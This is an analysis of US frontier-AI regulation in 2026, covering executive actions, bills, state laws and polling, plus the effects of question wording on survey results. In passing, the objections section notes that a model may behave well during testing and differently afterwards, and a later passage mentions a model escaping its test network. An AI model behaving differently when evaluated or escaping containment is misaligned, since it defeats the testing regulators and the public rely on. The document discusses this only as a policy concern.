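The benchmarks determine which models the framework covers. A high score means that a model is powerful, not that it is safe, so the benchmarks are not safety standards in Quinnipiac's sense. They cover only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might fall outside the framework. Even so, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*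 (2026) suggests that the order could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight.

The government has already restricted access to some AI models. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and calls the outcome a licensing system in practice.

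This might satisfy respondents who wanted the government to be able to stop a dangerous model, but those who wanted independent standards have less reason to be satisfied. With a standard, a company knows in advance what it must do, and others can judge whether it has done it. But the benchmarks are classified, and in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

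### The bills in Congress

On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups sent Senate leaders a letter setting out what they considered a minimum for federal law (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding, government-set safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. Those demands closely match the first three tests, and the letter predates Quinnipiac's interviews by more than a week.

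Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits. In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

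By early December there were three major proposals, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and give the government power to block dangerous models. They differ in what a company would have to do before the government intervened:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards.
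- The MONITOR Act, from Democratic Senator Adam Schiff, would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

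The FRONTIER Act would provide outside evaluation and a power to block, neither of which Quinnipiac asked about, but not the binding standards that 86% supported. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft pass all four tests. But most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not apply until the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed the draft in January 2027. None of the three goes as far as the pause that Sanders and Casar proposed.

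None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. In June, Trahan and Republican Representative Jay Obernolte had proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That proposal would have replaced state rules with federal ones, so respondents who wanted more regulation could have gotten less in some states.

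Anthropic circulated its own draft bill among lawmakers, and Politico published it on October 16. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would not require evaluators to have a license, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Without a licensing requirement, a company could look for the most agreeable evaluator, and it is unclear whose standards that evaluator would apply. The draft would also override some state laws, although Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

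Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. That is plausible given how quickly the Commerce Department acted in June. But a court hearing would make the government explain its reasons, which it did not have to do publicly when it used export controls.

Any of these bills that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

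### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is a small sum for companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and equipment, although the bad publicity might cost them more.

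Under SB 53, each developer writes its own framework. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law does not require developers to hire any. It also does not create an authority that approves models before release.

SB 53 could make parts of the White House accord enforceable. If a company included the promise of an external audit in the framework it publishes in California and then skipped the audit, it would violate its own framework and therefore state law. A cautious company might leave the promise out for that reason.

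New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law does not require an outside audit or a license.

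Few other states are likely to fill the gap soon. State legislatures are still working on AI, but Duball notes that they are focusing on narrower subjects, such as chatbots and automated decisions about people.

### The measures side by side

The table shows how each measure stood in early December 2026. For the bills, it describes what would happen if Congress passed them.

| Measure | Status | Binding | Standard written by an outsider | Outside check | Failing model can be held back |
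|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed September 29 | No | No | Yes, by an auditor the company hires | No |
| June executive order | Signed June 2 | No | No, only benchmarks of ability | Partly, through early access | Not under the order, but export controls have had this effect |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Yes | No binding standards | Yes | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
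| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes | Yes | Yes, by evaluators inside companies | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft | Under revision | Yes | Unclear | Yes, by unlicensed evaluators | Only through a court |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes | No | Not required | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | Yes | No | Not required | No |

Quinnipiac's question, read plainly, describes a binding requirement combined with a standard written by someone other than the developer. No measure in force or signed has both features. The state laws are binding but let each company write its own standard. The accord adds an outside auditor without creating a legal duty. A company that signed the accord and operates in California is covered by both the accord and state law, which comes closer to what respondents supported than either measure alone, but the company still writes its own standard.

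The poll cannot have prompted the accord, because Quinnipiac published its AI results a day after the signing. Bloomberg, in a report carried by Claims Journal, contrasted the results with the accord and described Trump's hands-off approach as under increased pressure. That pressure had many sources, including the breaches and the executives' own warnings. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft appeared two months after the poll and a month after the election. Even if their sponsors had quoted Quinnipiac's 86%, that would not show that the figure changed anyone's mind, since politicians often cite polls that support what they already want.

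### The case against mandatory standards

The administration's main objection is that rules would help China. On the day he signed the accord, Trump described AI as a race with no "second place" and said, "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot". In June, the White House argued more broadly that American companies lead the world in AI and that the government should work with them without imposing unnecessary regulation. Vice President JD Vance expressed the same preference on September 29, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

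The administration appears to accept some delay, since its framework allows up to 30 days of early access and it kept two of Anthropic's models off the market for 19 days. The argument about China is stronger against the SAFE AI draft's limits on how fast capabilities may grow, which could last for years.

Another objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, made this charge against legislation that Amodei proposed in November. Audits and paperwork cost a large company little relative to its revenue but could ruin a small competitor, so established developers may gain from strict rules even while objecting to them.

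Anthropic's draft bill supports part of this argument. The company tried to write the law that would govern it, and Hashim concluded that its business interests had won out over safety. But a captured regulator can be too lenient as easily as too strict, and critics complained that this bill was too weak, not that it would crush small competitors.

Voluntary standards don't protect against capture either. Under the accord, the companies write their own standards and hire their own auditors, and Trump planned to consult the industry before choosing who would oversee the agreement. Exempting small firms is a better safeguard, and SB 53 does this by applying its main duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Quinnipiac asked about all companies that develop AI systems, so a law that matched the question's wording would be more open to Sacks's objection than SB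 53 is.

The most practical objection is that nobody yet knows how to test these models well. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," Trump told reporters. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative solutions in an earlier House task force report. A law that specified particular tests could also become obsolete. A model may behave well during a test and differently afterwards, so a certificate could give false reassurance. Testing itself carries risks, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

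But the accord depends on the same immature tests. If those tests are too weak for outsiders to enforce a law, they are too weak for an auditor hired in December to reassure the public as well. Congress could also let a regulator choose the tests and update them as methods improve. Some useful requirements don't need a sophisticated test. An inspector can check whether a company isolates its test models from the internet or reported an incident on time without predicting everything the model might do.

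Uncertainty about tests is a stronger argument against requiring a license than against other standards. The MONITOR Act would create a regulator to decide whether each model was safe enough to release, and it could make serious mistakes by approving a dangerous model or blocking a safe one. Rules on security, reporting and internal controls depend less on the science of testing.

Some critics of the accord would rely more on the courts. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, called for "robust legal liability" along with regulation, Rugaber and colleagues reported. OpenAI already faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company that expects to pay for the damage its models cause has a reason to prevent it, even if no regulator has worked out the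 right test. But damages come only after the harm, so they would be of little use against human extinction, which 73% of Quinnipiac's respondents were concerned about.

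## How party, age, knowledge and question wording affect the answers

In March, Republicans and Democrats mostly leaned the same way on AI, but Democrats felt more strongly. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI, a gap of 21 points. Adding those who were somewhat concerned brings the figures to 89% and 78%, which narrows the gap to 11 points.

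The table breaks down three questions by group. All the figures come from the March 2026 poll of 1,397 adults, not the September one.

| Group, March 2026 | Very concerned about AI | Very or somewhat concerned | More harm than good in daily life | Government not doing enough to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 38% | 80% | 55% | 74% |
| Republicans | 28% | 78% | 52% | 59% |
| Democrats | 49% | 89% | 59% | 88% |
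| Independents | 42% | 80% | 58% | 80% |
| Men | 32% | 73% | 49% | 72% |
| Women | 44% | 87% | 61% | 75% |
| Four-year degree | 39% | 86% | 51% | 80% |
| No four-year degree | 38% | 77% | 58% | 71% |
| Born 1997–2008 | 35% | 78% | 55% | 78% |
| Born 1981–1996 | 39% | 81% | 52% | 75% |
| Born 1965–1980 | 36% | 79% | 57% | 76% |
| Born 1946–1964 | 39% | 82% | 58% | 74% |
| Born 1928–1945 | 31% | 72% | 48% | 55% |

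If the March sample had about the same party mix as Quinnipiac's May sample, the margin of error on a gap between Republicans and Democrats is roughly 9 points, so their 7-point difference on daily life could be due to chance.

Republicans and Democrats differed by 29 points on whether the government is doing enough to regulate AI. But that question asks people to judge the government, and a Republican who likes President Trump has a reason to say it is doing enough. The parties were much closer when Quinnipiac asked about a specific rule. Eighty-three percent of Republicans and 86% of Democrats wanted the federal government either to ban AI-generated images and audio in political advertisements or to require disclosure. Democrats preferred a ban by 45% to 41%, while Republicans preferred disclosure by 51% to 32%.

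### Why the parties have not moved apart

Attitudes toward AI follow party politics to some extent. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 adult volunteers, conducted from July 5 to August 1, 2026. Forty-four percent of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. In late 2024, Democrats had been the more confident party, at 56% to 45%. The most likely reason for the reversal is the change of president, since overall confidence hardly moved.

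Opinions on policy were much closer. In the same survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. The AI Policy Institute, which favors safeguards, also called party differences negligible in its June forced-choice questions. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) found the lack of strong polarization over AI puzzling, so they investigated it in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy.

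One possible explanation is that Republicans have not yet taken up Trump's position. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republican likely voters approved of Trump's overall job performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy. Another 42% were not sure, and they could still follow Trump if the parties argued more about AI. Political scientist Matt Levendusky sees an opening for both parties. In a statement from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Levendusky said that concern is bipartisan and that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do."

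### Sex, education and generation

Women were more worried about AI than men in March, and less likely to expect benefits from it. Fifty-one percent of men and 35% of women thought AI would do more good than harm in health care. Yet men and women were almost equally likely to say that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

Graduates were, if anything, less likely than other adults to expect harm in their daily lives, but they were 9 points more likely to want the government to do more. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, support for regulation also rose with education, age and income. Respondents with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job also supported regulation, but they favored safety over innovation by a smaller margin than others did.

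Generations hardly differed in their general concern about AI. The oldest group stood out on regulation mainly because 36% gave no opinion. Generations differed more when Quinnipiac asked about particular uses and effects of AI. Among adults born from 1997 on, 81% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 57% of those born before 1946. The youngest group opposed letting the military use AI to select targets by 69% to 24%, while the oldest supported it by 47% to 32%.

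The University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of October 2025 (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*) found a clearer age gap in general attitudes. When asked how risky AI would be for society, 57% of people aged 18 to 25 chose one of the top two answers on a five-point scale, compared with 44% of those 65 and over. The shares of Republicans (47%) and Democrats (49%) were nearly identical. The question may explain the contrast with Quinnipiac, because someone can think AI is dangerous for society without feeling very concerned about it.

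### What people know about AI

In March, 14% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they knew a great deal about AI, 31% a good amount, 34% just some and 19% hardly anything. More than half therefore held opinions on a subject they said they knew little about.

| Self-rated knowledge, March 2026 | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Very or somewhat excited | More harm than good in daily life | No opinion on daily life |
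|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50% | 79% | 44% | 54% | 5% |
| A good amount | 39% | 83% | 44% | 53% | 8% |
| Just some | 35% | 83% | 37% | 55% | 13% |
| Hardly anything | 31% | 70% | 12% | 61% | 17% |

People who claimed the most knowledge were the most likely to be very concerned, at 50% compared with 31% of those who claimed the least. They were also far more likely to be excited, but no more likely to expect harm in their daily lives. Knowing more, or feeling that one does, seems to go with both more concern and more excitement. Democrats claimed more knowledge than Republicans, but that would account for only about 2 points of the 19-point gap in concern.

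However, self-ratings are a poor measure of knowledge. Fifty-nine percent of adults told Rutgers that they understood the basics of how AI works. Respondents then judged whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate, and got 48% right on average. Guessing would give about 50%, though that comparison would be unfair if people could answer "not sure". Among people who used AI every day, 82% said they understood the basics, but the group's average score was 49%. Quinnipiac's 14% may therefore include many people who use chatbots a lot but know little about how they work.

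People's ratings of their own knowledge also depend on how the answer options are worded. Gallup found that 70% of Americans considered themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. Many of those who chose "somewhat" would probably have chosen "just some" in Quinnipiac's poll.

People who know little about AI have opinions that are easier to change, but learning more wouldn't necessarily turn them against standards. Graduates and people who know more about AI support regulation at least as much as others do, though they might reject a particular bill after reading it.

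A large middle group also has no fixed view. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 29% neither agreed nor disagreed that AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 30% gave that answer about making it worse. Seventy percent expected harmful unintended outcomes and 52% expected valuable ones, so at least 22% expected both. Expecting both is reasonable with a new technology, but it means that a pollster can get a majority by asking about either the harms or the benefits.

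### Agreeing with whatever the interviewer reads out

Survey researchers have measured the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups within the same sample. Because the groups differ only by chance, any large difference in their answers must come from the wording.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser collected many such tests in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). In one, 60% of one group in a sample agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and 57% of another group agreed that social conditions were more to blame. The two groups were alike, so at least 17% of people would apparently have agreed with whichever statement they heard, a tendency called acquiescence.

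Pew Research Center found a larger effect with a question about peace. Fifty-five percent agreed that the best way to ensure peace is through military strength. When respondents could choose between that statement and one in favor of diplomacy, only 33% chose military strength.

If Quinnipiac's 86% support for independent safety standards fell by the same 22 points, it would still be 64%. The effect would probably be smaller, because "support or oppose" invites less automatic agreement than "agree or disagree". The 22-point drop also depended partly on the attractive alternative that the peace question offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked respondents in June to choose between required safeguards and serious alternatives, between 62% and 66% chose the safeguards, close to the hypothetical 64%.

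### The questions that come before

An earlier question can change how people understand a later one. In 1979 Schuman, Presser and Jacob Ludwig asked whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. Sixty-one percent said yes when this question came first, but only 48% did when it followed a question about a pregnancy with a strong chance of a serious defect, probably because not wanting a child seemed a weaker reason by comparison. *Effect of Contextual Information on Survey Response* (2023) builds on this result with a series of experiments with online polls.

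Question order can have even bigger effects when the first question commits people to a principle. In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters in to send back the news as they saw it. Thirty-six percent said yes when this question came first. When it came after a question about whether Communist countries should let in American reporters, 73% said yes, since refusing would have looked unfair.

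Quinnipiac's releases do not always present questions in the order interviewers asked them. The March release put trust in AI before excitement about it, although interviewers had asked about excitement first. The September release starts with the threat to human survival, followed by harm in daily life, rogue agents, distrust of company leaders, and then guardrails and standards. If interviewers followed that order, respondents had spent several minutes on the dangers of AI before hearing a proposed remedy.

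We also can't tell from the old experiments how large such an effect would be, because one depended on a contrast between two reasons and the other on a sense of fairness. Quinnipiac could easily run a closer test by asking half of a sample about standards before mentioning extinction.

### Leaving out the other side

Schuman and Presser also tested what happens when a question includes an argument against a proposal. Adding "or do you oppose this?" made little difference, because people already know they can say no. A counterargument had more effect. Thirty-eight percent supported a law requiring people to lower the heat in their homes during a fuel shortage, but only 29% did when the question added that the law might be too difficult to enforce. Support for requiring all workers in a unionized company to join the union fell from 32% to 23% when the question offered the alternative of leaving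 the decision to the individual.

Quinnipiac's counterargument, that the standards could slow development, was weak because many respondents wanted a slowdown anyway. If a stronger one lowered support for the standards by 9 points, it would still be 77%. Some counterarguments could lower support by more than that. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reported that respondents in Politico's September poll split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries.

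The name of a policy can affect support for it as much as the arguments do. Since the 1980s the General Social Survey, an academic survey, has asked some respondents whether the country spends too little on "welfare" and others whether it spends too little on "assistance to the poor". Typically a little over 20% say yes for welfare and more than 60% for assistance to the poor. "Guardrails" and "safety standards" are likewise pleasant words for something that many people would call government regulation. Days before Quinnipiac's interviews, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted government regulation of AI, about 20 points below the 86% for standards. Other differences between the two polls may account for part of the gap, but the words "government" and "regulation" both put off some conservatives.

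"AI" means different things to different people. In 2025 an Ipsos poll found Americans almost evenly split on whether AI's benefits outweigh its costs, while in a Pew survey 50% were concerned about AI and 10% excited. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes a replication of one of these polls and attributes the disagreement to what respondents think "AI" means. In March, Quinnipiac's interviewers described AI as technology that lets computers do tasks such as "creating text, images, and making decisions". Someone thinking of a chatbot may want different standards from someone thinking of an autonomous weapon.

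### Experiments with AI questions

The few experiments on question wording in AI policy polls have found smaller effects than the classic wording experiments. In April 2023 YouGov split a sample into three groups and asked each about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% with no background information, 61% when the question mentioned the case for a pause, and 60% when it mentioned the cases for and against. Differences this small may be due to chance.

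Naming Senator Bernie Sanders lowered support for the stock-transfer proposal in Verasight's poll by 5 points. Any safety standard that comes to be known by a politician's name could lose support in the same way.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) described AI's effect on the environment to 2,142 Americans as either positive or negative. The positive version lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidizing it. The environment has little to do with whether a model can escape its test network, so some people seem to base their views on regulation on whether they like AI in general. Advertisements about new medicines might therefore weaken support for safety standards even if they don't mention the standards.

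Several studies have presented both sides before asking people's views. Lundgren and Tallberg found their 12-point advantage for safety after respondents had read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks. The preference was particularly strong in the United States. In the 2025 Maryland survey, majorities of both parties supported all five regulatory proposals. Steven Kull, who directs the program behind the survey, told the University of Maryland that the public is wary of government regulation but "more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI."

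The Maryland survey has two weaknesses as evidence on persuasion. Every respondent heard the arguments, so the survey had no comparison group to show how much the arguments changed people's minds. The response rate was also 7.9%, and the weighting counted some people 18 times as heavily as others (Program for Public Consultation questionnaire, 2025). The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a stronger design from October 2025, in which 202 people from across the country discussed AI rules and researchers compared them with control groups. But the participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers, not standards for frontier models.

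People who know little about AI risk may also change their minds the most. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70%. The less familiar people had been with the subject, the more their estimates tended to move (a correlation of −0.38). The audience was not representative of the general public, since they chose to spend an evening on this topic and their median estimate was already 50%, but the result is some evidence that hearing the issue debated can increase concern.

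### What happened to background checks for gun buyers

A political campaign lasts months, compared with a few minutes for an experiment. Polls on background checks for gun buyers show how far support for a very popular policy can fall in that time. In February 2013, Quinnipiac found that 92% of voters supported background checks for all gun buyers, including 91% of voters in households with a gun. Gallup put support among adults at 86% in October 2015.

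In November 2016, two states voted on measures to extend background checks to most private gun sales. Nevada's Question 1 passed with 50.4% of the vote, by about 10,000 votes out of 1.1 million. Maine's Question 3 failed with 48.2%.

Nate Cohn of The New York Times estimated in 2022, from large surveys, that more than 80% of people in Nevada and in Maine favored background checks. Support at the ballot box was at least 30 points lower than that in both states. The many gun owners there don't explain the gap, because the estimates were for those same states. Opponents' spending doesn't fully explain it either, since supporters spent more in both states.

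The most important reason is probably that pollsters ask about a principle, while voters had to decide on a detailed statute. The principle sounds like common sense, and many people believe it is already the law. The statutes ran to several pages and required most private sellers to complete a sale or transfer through a licensed dealer, so opponents could talk about lending a rifle to a friend, and owners could picture the inconvenience. Voters who are unsure about a complicated measure also tend to vote no, whereas an unsure survey respondent can say yes without consequence.

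Party loyalty also seems to have mattered. Hillary Clinton won about 48% of the vote in both states that day, close to the share for background checks. Many people may have voted on the measures along party lines after politicians and gun groups had spent months telling them which side was theirs. Washington State passed a similar measure with 59% in 2014, so support does not have to fall as far, though 59% is still far below 90%.

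### Would AI standards fall as far?

The comparison holds best for the difference between supporting a principle and passing a law. Like "background checks", "independent safety standards" is a vague phrase that is easy to agree with. A bill would have to settle the details that Quinnipiac's question left open, and opponents could attack each decision. AI companies and their investors also have far more money than the gun lobby.

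The comparison with gun background checks fails because the burden would fall on different people. A background check inconveniences voters who buy or sell guns, and roughly four in ten American households have a gun. Safety standards would mainly inconvenience a handful of companies whose leaders most people distrust. The industry would also have trouble persuading people that it has a better plan. In Verasight's June survey, 43% thought rules drafted by the industry would be designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they would mainly protect the public.

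That could change if standards took something away from users. Rutgers found that 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool and 27% used AI every day. A rule that made a popular chatbot slower or more expensive would annoy a lot of people. But few of them see using a chatbot as a right or part of their identity, as many gun owners see owning a gun. And 48% of daily users are worried about AI.

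The parties were also already far apart on guns in 2016, whereas they still mostly agree on AI. This makes a fall of 30 points less likely at first, but the agreement may not last, because many people have barely begun to think about AI. If party leaders took opposite sides, they might sway these people more easily than they could on guns, where most people had held their views for years.

The 2026 votes on data centers suggest the opposite, since the side that wanted limits won almost everywhere. But those voters could picture the building and the electricity bill, while a testing requirement for frontier models is much more abstract.

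Federal standards would not go to a referendum. In April 2013, when about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on gun buyers, a bill to expand them got 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate.
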